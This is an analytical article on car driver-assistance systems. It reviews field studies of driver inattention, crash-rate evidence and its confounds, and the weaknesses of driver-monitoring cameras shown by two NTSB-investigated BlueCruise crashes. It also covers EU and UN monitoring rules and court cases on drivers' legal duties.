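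A more reliable system can still be safer even if drivers watch the road less. A driver who looks away for 10% of the distance with the first system misses one necessary intervention every 1,000 km. With the second, she would miss one every 10,000 km even if she never watched the road. She would be worse off with the second system only if she had looked away for less than 1% of the distance with the first. Reduced attention can therefore cancel much of the benefit of a more reliable system, but it would take an extreme change in behaviour to cancel all of it.

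The calculation also assumes that drivers look away at random, but they tend to look away when the road ahead seems clear. This protects them from hazards they could have seen coming, but not from a sudden steering error.

### Ten drivers and one car

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether drivers become less attentive. Researchers from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, lent ten people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had both ACC and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring, so each driver could use either system or neither. Cameras recorded when drivers took both hands off the wheel or handled a phone or the car's electronics.

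The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to do these things. With ACC, they did them about as often as in manual driving, or less often. This difference would be expected if having to steer keeps drivers attentive. The drivers were on ordinary trips, with no experimenter in the car.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) had publicised the study with different figures. The institute then found errors in how the Volvo videos had been coded. The researchers recoded all of them and dropped a second group of ten drivers, who had driven a Range Rover.

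According to the institute's correction, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist after a month as at the beginning. This seems to mix up two comparisons. In a later analysis of the same ten drivers, the odds of having both hands off during the last two weeks were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The odds with Pilot Assist were 9.6 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two.

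Both ratios overstate the change. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the next two. The second figure amounts to less than four minutes, out of about one hour of driving by all ten people combined.

### Nineteen more drivers

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) added 19 drivers to the original ten in their later analysis, *Rinse and repeat*. Volvo's software changed twice during the project, so they divided the drivers into three groups: A drove before either update, B between the two, and C after both. This time they also counted eating, grooming and other tasks that occupy a driver's eyes and hands.

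| Group | Weeks | Manual | ACC | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| | 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| | 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| | 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

*Share of motorway driving time spent on tasks that take the eyes and hands.*

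Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted by the end. This fits the idea that people are careful with a new system and relax once it has worked for a while. But these groups used Pilot Assist very little. In group B's last two weeks, the increase was almost entirely in tasks like eating and grooming, and 24.7% of 0.6 hours is about nine minutes, so one person's meals could have noticeably changed the result.

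Group C used Pilot Assist far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start, so weeks of experience can't fully explain the distraction. The researchers had recruited this group because they drove a lot on motorways, and had trained them with more emphasis on the systems' benefits. Any of these differences, or the new software, could have mattered. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people who spend a lot of time on roads where the system works well may adapt to it sooner.

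The results for ACC are less clear than in the 2021 paper. Group B's odds of being distracted in the last two weeks were twice as high with ACC as in manual driving. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate four-week trial with ten drivers. Disengagement increased more with ACC than in manual driving, although handling a phone and taking both hands off the wheel increased only in manual driving. Drivers can become complacent with ACC too, but the largest changes came with Pilot Assist.

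### Learning what the car will tolerate

Drivers can also learn how much inattention the car allows. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver was moving the steering wheel.

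From the first week to the fourth, initial warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated because the driver didn't respond fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated. In the seconds around the initial warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from the road and the car's display rose by 9. Drivers also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended than they had in the first week.

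Four drivers ignored the warnings for so long that Autopilot locked them out for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same person.

The number of warnings is a poor measure of inattention, because in about half of the cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Mueller and colleagues also analysed behaviour only around the warnings, so they can't say how attentive drivers were on the rest of the trip. Still, within weeks the drivers changed their behaviour to suit the car's rules, which covered handling the wheel but not watching the road.

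Regular users of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot said they were more likely to eat or text while driving with the system on, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022).

### A month without assistance first

A long-term study from Delft, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict these results. Participants were given a Tesla or a BMW and drove it without assistance for a month, then used the automation as they liked for about two months. The researchers could analyse data from only ten drivers. On motorways, these drivers used ACC and lane keeping together about 60% of the time, and the range of their head movements did not change consistently as they gained experience.

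But head movements are a poor measure of attention. The researchers had hoped to use them to work out where each driver was looking, but their method was right only 69% of the time, which they considered too inaccurate to use. A driver who reads a phone in her lap may lower only her eyes. So the study is weak evidence that the drivers stayed as attentive as they had been at first.

Drivers had no assistance in the study's first month. Once partial automation was available, they turned their heads more when driving manually than they had in that month, probably because they had started to save manual driving for situations that needed more looking around, such as lane changes. Partial automation therefore seemed to reduce head movement when compared with this later manual driving, but it made no difference when compared with the first month.

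The Volvo trials had no such month. If those drivers also switched Pilot Assist off when traffic became difficult, their manual driving included fewer quiet stretches in which they could eat or do other things, and comparing it with Pilot Assist driving exaggerates how much the system distracted them. The increase from the first fortnight to the second in groups A and B is harder to explain this way, because both measurements come from driving with Pilot Assist on.

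Strayer and colleagues filmed 30 drivers commuting for six to eight weeks and tried to control for road and traffic conditions. Over time, warnings became more frequent and drivers did more things unrelated to driving. But the increase in unrelated activities was not reliably larger with automation on than with it off, so drivers may simply have become comfortable in a new car. Joel Cooper, who worked on that study, and other researchers report that automation did not by itself make drivers more tired or fidgety. Drivers were switching it on when the road was undemanding and they were already at risk of fatigue.

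The drivers told Strayer and colleagues that they felt increasingly comfortable using the automation without watching it closely, but how much they trusted it did not seem to affect how attentive they were. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that drivers come to trust a system with a good record and so check it less. They may just get into the habit of looking away, without forming any opinion about the system.

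### Does it show in crashes?

A driver who looks away more will not necessarily crash more, because the car may prevent enough crashes to make up for it. The best evidence that a car can prevent crashes comes from automatic emergency braking, which does not change the driver's task.

UMTRI (2026), a transport research institute at the University of Michigan, compared records of about 12 million General Motors vehicles with more than 700,000 crashes reported to police in 18 states. Emergency braking led to 57% fewer injury crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead. Lane keeping assistance led to 14% fewer injury crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

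Nobody knew exactly how far each of these vehicles had travelled, so the researchers used crashes that emergency braking can't prevent as a stand-in for distance. A car that spends more time in traffic is more likely to hit the car ahead, but also more likely to be struck from behind. The reduction is therefore

1 − (striking / struck, with the system) / (striking / struck, without it).

Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 200 times for every 200 times another vehicle hits them from behind, while cars with it hit the vehicle ahead only 86 times for every 200. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.43, a reduction of 57%. This method would exaggerate the benefit if cars that brake by themselves get hit from behind more often. The researchers also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

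The evidence for ACC is weaker. In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the IIHS's sister organisation, found that BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property, and those that also had ACC had 25% fewer. On the Nissan Rogue, emergency braking reduced these claims by 8%, and adding ACC did not reduce them further.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that the BMWs with ACC also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph. Because emergency braking also affects crashes, the BMW result is *confounded*, and nobody can say how much of the extra benefit came from ACC.

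Newer results have the same problem. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that Mazdas with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, while those with the largest bundle of features had 39% fewer. But in the bundles listed by HLDI (2025), ACC came with lane departure warning and automatic high beams, so these figures don't isolate its effect. The most noticeable gains came with better front emergency braking and automatic braking in reverse, which prevents bumps in car parks.

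### Fewer crashes where nobody uses it

In 2021 studies of Nissans and BMWs, HLDI found no additional reduction in claims from partial automation on either make. It had concluded in an earlier bulletin that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that partial automation could not have prevented, so a real benefit might not show up in them. Cicchino therefore looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes reported to police in 17 states, and separated motorways and similar roads from roads with limits of 35 mph or less.

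On motorways, Rogues with partial automation and emergency braking had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone. ACC with emergency braking was associated with 10% fewer, which was not statistically significant. On slow roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation, Rogues equipped with it had 43% fewer rear-end crashes. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference.

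Cars with partial automation also had fewer lane-departure crashes on both kinds of road, and on motorways the difference was largest in the dark. Better headlights may be one explanation. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two sets of headlights. Their owners may also have been more careful drivers, or driven more on motorways.

For the BMWs, partial automation was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than lane departure prevention alone. The margin of error runs from 32% fewer to 17% more, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or some harm.

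Cicchino concludes that carmakers and drivers should treat partial automation as a convenience until there is strong evidence that it makes driving safer. That seems right, but her results aren't evidence that distraction cancels out the benefits. She didn't know whether the systems were on when the cars crashed, and both systems were early designs. The potential effect on all crashes is also small, because only 6% of American crashes reported to police in 2021 were of these types and on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their miles there and it prevented half of these crashes while in use, the total would fall by only 1.5%.

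Researchers can learn more when the car records whether the system is on. For *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected data from 5,829 vehicles with Super Cruise. The project included General Motors staff. In free-flowing traffic, the same vehicles braked hard 37% less often with Super Cruise on than with it off, on the same stretches of road at similar times of day. This suggests smoother driving, though it doesn't show how drivers would cope if the system failed.

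The cars covered 2.8 million miles with Super Cruise on without a crash serious enough to trigger an automatic emergency call. The true rate of such crashes could still be as high as about one in 930,000 miles (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

### Why miles per crash don't settle it

Tesla customers had driven 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) by May 2026, according to The Next Web. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for average American driving. Those rates would make driving with FSD eight times as safe as the average.

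Part of the gap may come from where people use it. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* quotes Tesla's baseline rates for ordinary driving, which are one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, drivers using a system with no effect on safety would have one major collision per 1.25 million miles if 90% of those miles were on highways. If only 30% of their miles without it were on highways, they would have one per 630,000 miles, so the system would appear to cut their collision rate by about half.

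Road type can't fully explain Tesla's claim, because 5.3 million miles is also well above the highway baseline. But the drivers and cars differ too. The average American car is older than the average Tesla and less likely to have emergency braking, and its driver may be younger or poorer. The Next Web also notes that Tesla counts crashes differently from the government data it uses for comparison.

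Tesla therefore prefers to compare FSD with Teslas that people drive manually, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison. This removes most differences between cars and in how they record crashes, but drivers still choose when to use the system. Koopman calculates that the 6.4 billion FSD miles Tesla had reported by late 2025 came to only about 2,200 per car with the feature, so owners must have done much of their driving without it. In *Article 39*, a set of FSD data that includes tests in European cities, Tesla acknowledges that these choices may bias the comparison and that sorting the miles by road type doesn't fully solve the problem.

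LeBlanc and colleagues found that Super Cruise drivers were about twice as likely to use the system in free-flowing traffic as when traffic flowed freely only half the time, and 1.67 times as likely to use it in dry weather as in moderate rain. If Tesla drivers behave similarly, they tend to drive the difficult miles themselves, and any crashes on those miles count as manual-driving crashes.

A carmaker could avoid much of this by making the feature unavailable on randomly chosen days. The same people would drive the same cars on much the same roads, and the company could compare all crashes on days when the feature was available, whether or not anyone had switched it on, with all crashes on days when it wasn't.

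## Cameras and sensors that check the driver's attention

Some cars detect drowsiness from changes in how the driver steers, and warn her. The Mach-E has such a warning, but the NTSB notes that it works only while the driver is steering. When BlueCruise steers, the car follows the lane equally well whether the driver is alert or asleep. Automatic steering therefore removes the driver's strongest reason to watch the road, as well as the easiest way to tell whether she is watching it.

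A *driver monitoring system* tries to replace that evidence with sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive and warn her if she isn't. To intervene in time, she must have her eyes on the road, notice the hazard and be ready to act on it. Many cars also require her hands on the wheel. Sensors can measure some of these things much better than others.

### What the sensors measure

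The simplest sensor measures torque, the twisting force the driver puts on the steering wheel. Carmakers use it to infer whether her hands are on the wheel, but it is unreliable. Drivers in the month-long Tesla trial often got warnings when they already had a hand on the wheel, and a weight attached to the wheel can register as a hand. The sensor also can't detect where the driver is looking. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and had detected torque from the driver for 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. The NTSB later asked six carmakers to find a better method.

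A camera pointed at the driver's face is usually the better method. In the Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column. Software assigns the driver's gaze to zones such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen and the footwells, and counts only gaze at the windscreen as attentive.

Such a camera can usually detect whether a driver is facing the road, but not whether she is attending to a particular hazard. The Mach-E's gaze tracking can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. At 100 metres, that is about 7 metres, or two motorway lanes, so the camera can't distinguish a look at a stopped car in her own lane from one at a moving car in the next. Even perfect tracking would show only where her eyes were pointing, and the test-track drivers who hit a car or a bag had been looking straight at it.

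Readiness to act is even harder to measure. A driver may see a stopped car but wait for the system to brake, or may be too drunk to respond in time. Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

### The five-second rule

BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted once she has looked away from the road for five straight seconds. It then shows a warning on the instrument display and sounds a chime. If she is looking at the instruments at the time, the chime comes three seconds later. If she still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous, along with an added alert she can feel. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if the lane lines aren't visible. In hands-required mode, a separate series of warnings starts after 15 seconds without torque on the wheel.

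The five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects a look at the road, even one of only 0.2 seconds, which is far too short. The timer needs some way to reset, or a driver who occasionally checked her speed would eventually get a warning.

Suppose a driver looks at her phone for 4.5 seconds, looks at the road for half a second, and keeps repeating this. Her eyes are off the road for

4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5) = 90% of the time.

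Suppose a system warns a driver only when a single look away from the road lasts five seconds. If she looks away twelve times in a minute, for 4.5 seconds each time, she gets no warning even though her eyes are off the road for 54 seconds. At 75 mph, the car travels 150 metres during each of those looks. If she instead alternates between 0.2 seconds looking at the road and 4.9 seconds looking away, her eyes are off the road 96% of the time, and she still gets no warning.

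How much a driver can learn from a half-second glance depends on what she expects to see. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of traffic. When half of the clips contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to judge 80% of the clips correctly, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver supervising a fairly reliable system encounters hazards that require her to act even less often than that 1%.

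### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving a Mach-E home to Houston at night, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 metres, which gave him 12 seconds to react. Another driver reached the Honda first and changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the man nor his car braked or swerved before the Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

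The monitoring system had warned him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. It also recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He had been following directions to a charging station, and they would have appeared on that screen. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police.

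He watched the road for one second out of the five. (One passage of the NTSB report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, but the itemised record adds up to 1.0.) Each of his looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car electronics, and each look at the road reset the timer. The system therefore classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until the crash.

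When he first looked up in those five seconds, the Honda was about 120 metres away. A driver who recognised the danger at once, took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 7 metres per second squared would still have hit it, but at about 26 mph. He might also have had time to steer around it.

The NTSB estimates that the driver's eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, including the longer looks that triggered the two warnings. The period must have been slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the look that triggered the first warning began at least 34 seconds before the crash. Even so, he looked away a great deal for a driver whom the system classified as attentive.

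The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Mach-E driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It named two contributing factors, the car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda and the place where the Honda had stopped. The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles in any case when the car is traveling above 65 mph. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk, which may be why he had stopped there. Police found no sign that the Mach-E's driver had been drinking.

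### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a Toyota Prius was broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. They were in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A car ahead of the Mach-E swerved around them, went out of control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E then ran into the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died; one had been standing in the road and the other getting out of his car. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver had braked or swerved.

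The Mach-E's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds. After the first minute, the system warned her for looking away. For the last five seconds, it recorded that her eyes were on the road and she was attentive, this time with high confidence.

A photograph that the system took two seconds before the crash shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, holding something that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. According to her phone records, she wasn't making a call or sending a text, but the records would not show whether she was using an app.

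The NTSB tested whether the system would detect a driver looking at a phone held between the top of the steering wheel and the road. Investigators put a man about as tall as the driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the driver's in the photograph and had him look at a phone held first sideways and then upright. Both times, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't see a phone held there.

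The woman had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates from a later hospital test that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

Because of her speed, she had less time to see the Elantra and needed more distance to stop. At 71 mph, the curve and crest of the road gave her a view of it for at most about five seconds, and the car that swerved may have hidden it for part of that time. At 45 mph, she would have had almost eight seconds. With the same reaction time and braking as before, she would have needed 59 metres to stop from 45 mph, compared with 122 metres from 72 mph.

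The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because alcohol, possibly compounded by cannabis, had impaired her and she was distracted, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise, which let her use hands-free mode at 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

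This crash is weaker evidence against driver monitoring than the one in San Antonio. A drunk driver going that fast might have hit the Elantra without any automation, and even if a camera had recognised the phone, the driver was in a poor state to respond to a warning. The San Antonio driver was apparently sober, knew his car and had a long, clear view. He needed a warning that took account of his repeated short looks, but the system was not designed to give one.

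### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it, and time its warnings to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with Level 2 systems. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to restrict how far above the speed limit the car will go. At the time, drivers could set even the speed-limiting system to allow 20 mph over the limit.

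Other recommendations concern the information that investigators and carmakers get after a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Without Ford's help, the police could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on in either car. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars to record what their Level 2 systems were doing and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. It also asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds.

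Finally, it again called for all new cars to detect alcohol-impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The government missed the November 2024 deadline that Congress had set for a rule on this. Such a system seems a more promising way to prevent a crash like the one in Philadelphia than a better gaze camera.

### General warnings and conditions for automation

Some rules on driver monitoring require cars to warn distracted drivers, with or without automation, and others set conditions for letting the car steer.

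The European Union's distraction warning is of the general kind. All new cars and vans have needed it since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), a car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. Conditions that interfere with the tracking can add up to 1.5 seconds. The driver can turn the warning off until she next starts the car, and the car doesn't have to slow down if she ignores it.

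Monitoring has more force when the driver must pay attention to use the automation. BlueCruise won't switch on unless the driver is looking at the road, and it eventually slows the car if she stops looking. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems in Europe, also requires this kind of monitoring. Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* explains that these systems must have effective ways to warn a driver who is not engaged.

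| Rule or rating | When it applies | What it requires or tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | All driving from 20 km/h, with exceptions | Warning after 3.5 s looking down at 50 km/h or more, or 6 s at 20–50 km/h | Compulsory in new cars, but the driver can turn it off |
| UN Regulation 171 | While a Level 2 system is on | Warnings when the driver is not engaged | Compulsory for approval |
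| Euro NCAP | Rating of the car's driver monitoring | Warning after one look of 3 s; detection of 10 s of looking away within 30 s, and of phone use | Voluntary, but needed for top ratings |
| IIHS | While a Level 2 system is on | Accuracy of eye and head tracking; response to a phone-like object in the hand or a weight on the wheel | Voluntary |
| BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | While BlueCruise is on | Warning after one look of 5 s | Ford's own design |

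The EU rule allows the general warning to switch off automatically while a Level 2 system is running, provided that the system has "appropriate" monitoring of its own. The 3.5-second limit therefore needn't apply while the car is steering, which is when looking away is easiest and drivers most need monitoring.

The rule would also have missed much of what went wrong in the two American crashes. It times only looks more than 30 degrees below eye level, and by default it excludes the windscreen and a 10-degree margin around it, so it probably wouldn't count looks at a phone on top of the steering wheel. Carmakers decide how long the driver must look up to reset the timer, as long as they ignore gaze shifts of up to 0.05 seconds, so a reset after 0.2 seconds, like Ford's, seems to be allowed.

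Repeated glances away from the road were already known to be dangerous. A review on the European Commission's website found that drivers often look back and forth between the road and a distraction, and it cites a threshold of more than two seconds off the road in any six. The San Antonio driver looked away for four of the last five seconds before the crash. The final rule lets carmakers add warnings for repeated glances but does not require them to.

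Euro NCAP's criteria, as the NTSB describes them, are much stricter. A driver must look at the road for two full seconds to reset the timer. The driver who looks at her phone for 4.5 seconds at a time would get a warning after three seconds. If she shortened her looks to 2.9 seconds, with half a second on the road in between, her total time looking at the phone would reach ten seconds after 11.5 seconds.

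She could still get round this if a two-second look at the road clears the whole total. She could take three looks away of 2.9 seconds each, watch the road for two seconds and start again, and her eyes would be off the road 74% of the time. Few people would time themselves this carefully, although the drivers in the Tesla trial adapted to their car's rules within weeks. A good rating is no guarantee either. Both the IIHS and the American magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems.

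GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes draft amendments to UN Regulation 171 that would strengthen driver monitoring and let the automation do more. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), cars could overtake without asking the driver, who could take her hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere. Norway's delegate welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

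China, which was still developing its own national standard, asked whether there was evidence that the existing UN rules were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments were meant to add new uses, not to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said that safety data from any country would be welcome. The general distraction warning is also spreading beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that a UN regulation based on the European one was adopted in March 2026.

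### Do warnings improve more than gaze?

The most useful safety data would show whether a driver who has been warned responds sooner to a hazard. The Tesla and Volvo field studies published in 2025 don't show this, because they didn't put a hazard in front of the drivers.

The two BlueCruise crashes show what can happen after a warning. In Philadelphia, the camera classified the driver's eyes as back on the road within three seconds of the warning, and 23 seconds later she hit the Elantra. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the screen again within three seconds of his second warning. The warnings moved both drivers' eyes, at least briefly, but did not make either driver attentive. However, the NTSB investigates crashes, so these are cases in which monitoring failed, and nobody knows how many other drivers looked up at a chime and braked in time.

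A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, cited by the NTSB, also suggests that getting drivers to look up sooner does some good. In the study, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving about two and a half seconds to avoid a collision. When drivers had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often than when they had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, after which they took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. The benefit may be smaller for drivers supervising an assistance system, because they might wait for the car to act, whereas the drivers in the study were driving manually.

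Monitoring will therefore probably prevent some crashes caused by looking away, but few caused by misplaced trust. To address misplaced trust, the NTSB prefers designs that keep the driver involved. It cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that yield to light pressure on the wheel, so that driver and car steer together and the driver regains a little of the steering that used to keep her attentive. The car then keeps less exactly to the middle of the lane. The driver can feel this, and it discourages her from leaving everything to the system. The method works only when her hands are on the wheel.

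### False alarms, privacy and annoyance

The cabin camera is the most contentious part of the new European rules, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*.

One complaint is that such systems will warn drivers who are paying attention. The European Commission's annex requires carmakers to minimise these false alarms, but its approval test is undemanding. The test needs only one driver, who by default has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask. Many drivers wear glasses, as the man in San Antonio did, and a system that passes could still misread them often.

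A needless chime from a driver monitoring system does far less harm than needless braking, so more false alarms are acceptable from it than from an emergency braking system. But drivers who get enough false warnings will stop taking them seriously. Waiting longer before each warning would reduce the false ones, but it would also delay the warnings that drivers need.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. The EU rule forbids the distraction warning system from identifying the driver, and lets it continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, within a closed system. This protection is substantial but covers only the distraction warning. Owners must agree to share data with Ford before they first use BlueCruise, although they can withdraw later and keep the feature. In a random sample of cars, the shared data included when the driver looked away and when she got a warning.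 The camera also saves a picture of her when the car crashes.

Without these records, no one would know what the two drivers were doing, and the NTSB wants cars to keep more of them. A fair compromise would be for the car to store data from a short period around each crash and transmit very little otherwise. Twenty or thirty seconds would have been much more informative than the five the Mach-E's camera system kept, and would still reveal nothing about trips without a crash.

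A driver who finds the general attention warning intolerable can turn it off each time she starts the car. This option is sensible when she is steering, but it would make much less sense for hands-free driving, where monitoring has to keep her attentive because steering no longer does. If she doesn't want a camera checking her eyes, she can steer the car herself instead of using the hands-free system.

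## What the law expects of a driver using assistance

The NTSB can say what caused a crash, as it did for the two involving BlueCruise, but it can't punish anyone or award damages. Courts can do both, and they may reach different conclusions about the same crash depending on the kind of case.

In a criminal case, the state has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver committed an offence. Speeding is usually an offence whether or not the driver meant to speed, while manslaughter requires at least some negligence. In a civil case, an injured person seeks compensation and has to show only that the driver's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. Under product liability, a branch of civil law, a carmaker may also have to pay if a defective design or an inadequate warning contributed to the injury, even if the driver was careless too.

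The duty to supervise matters in all of these cases, because both prosecutors and injured people can use a driver's failure to watch the road as evidence against her. SAE's standard describes the duty but is not law. In most places the duty comes from ordinary traffic rules, many of which were written before cars could steer themselves.

### "Driving" with cruise control

Police radar caught Milton Packin going 69 mph in a 50 mph zone in New Jersey. He said he had set his cruise control to 50 that morning, just after having it repaired, and that the car "took off" while he wasn't looking at the speedometer. In *State v. Packin* (1969), he argued to the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court that the device, not he, had been driving, and that he had intended to obey the limit.

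The court rejected both arguments. The judges held that a motorist who entrusts his car to an automatic device is still driving it and cannot escape his obligations by delegating a task to a machine. His intentions were irrelevant to a speeding charge. They added that he only had to touch the brake to slow the car.

Keith Baker was driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone in Kansas, and said that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating. He said he pressed the off button, pressed the coast button and tapped the brakes, but none of these worked immediately. In *State v. Baker* (1977), he conceded that speeding required no intent but argued that it still had to be a voluntary act.

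The Court of Appeals of Kansas agreed that a driver has a defence if he speeds because of something unforeseen that he didn't cause and couldn't prevent. But it held that a faulty cruise control doesn't qualify. It reasoned that brakes and throttles are essential parts of a car, whereas Baker had chosen to hand part of the driving to cruise control. The judges also noted that he had been able to stop when the police told him to. His sentence was $10 and costs.

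Courts have also disagreed about whether to convict drivers when essential parts fail. The Kansas opinion cites a Minnesota driver who was not convicted after his brakes failed at a flashing red light, and an Ohio bus driver who was convicted after his brakes failed at a stop sign.

The two cruise control decisions rest on different reasons. Packin could easily have corrected the fault if he had looked at his speedometer. Baker apparently did try to correct it, so he was guilty mainly because he had switched the device on. That reasoning holds drivers responsible for a machine even during the seconds when they can't override it, which is tolerable when the penalty is a $10 fine but would be very harsh in a manslaughter case.

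### Prosecutions after fatal crashes

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at about 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, probably the first felony charges in the United States against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

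Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights at the time, so stopping was entirely Riad's job, much as keeping to the speed limit was Packin's. But because Riad didn't contest the charges, no jury decided whether relying on Autopilot made him less guilty than a driver who ran the same light while steering.

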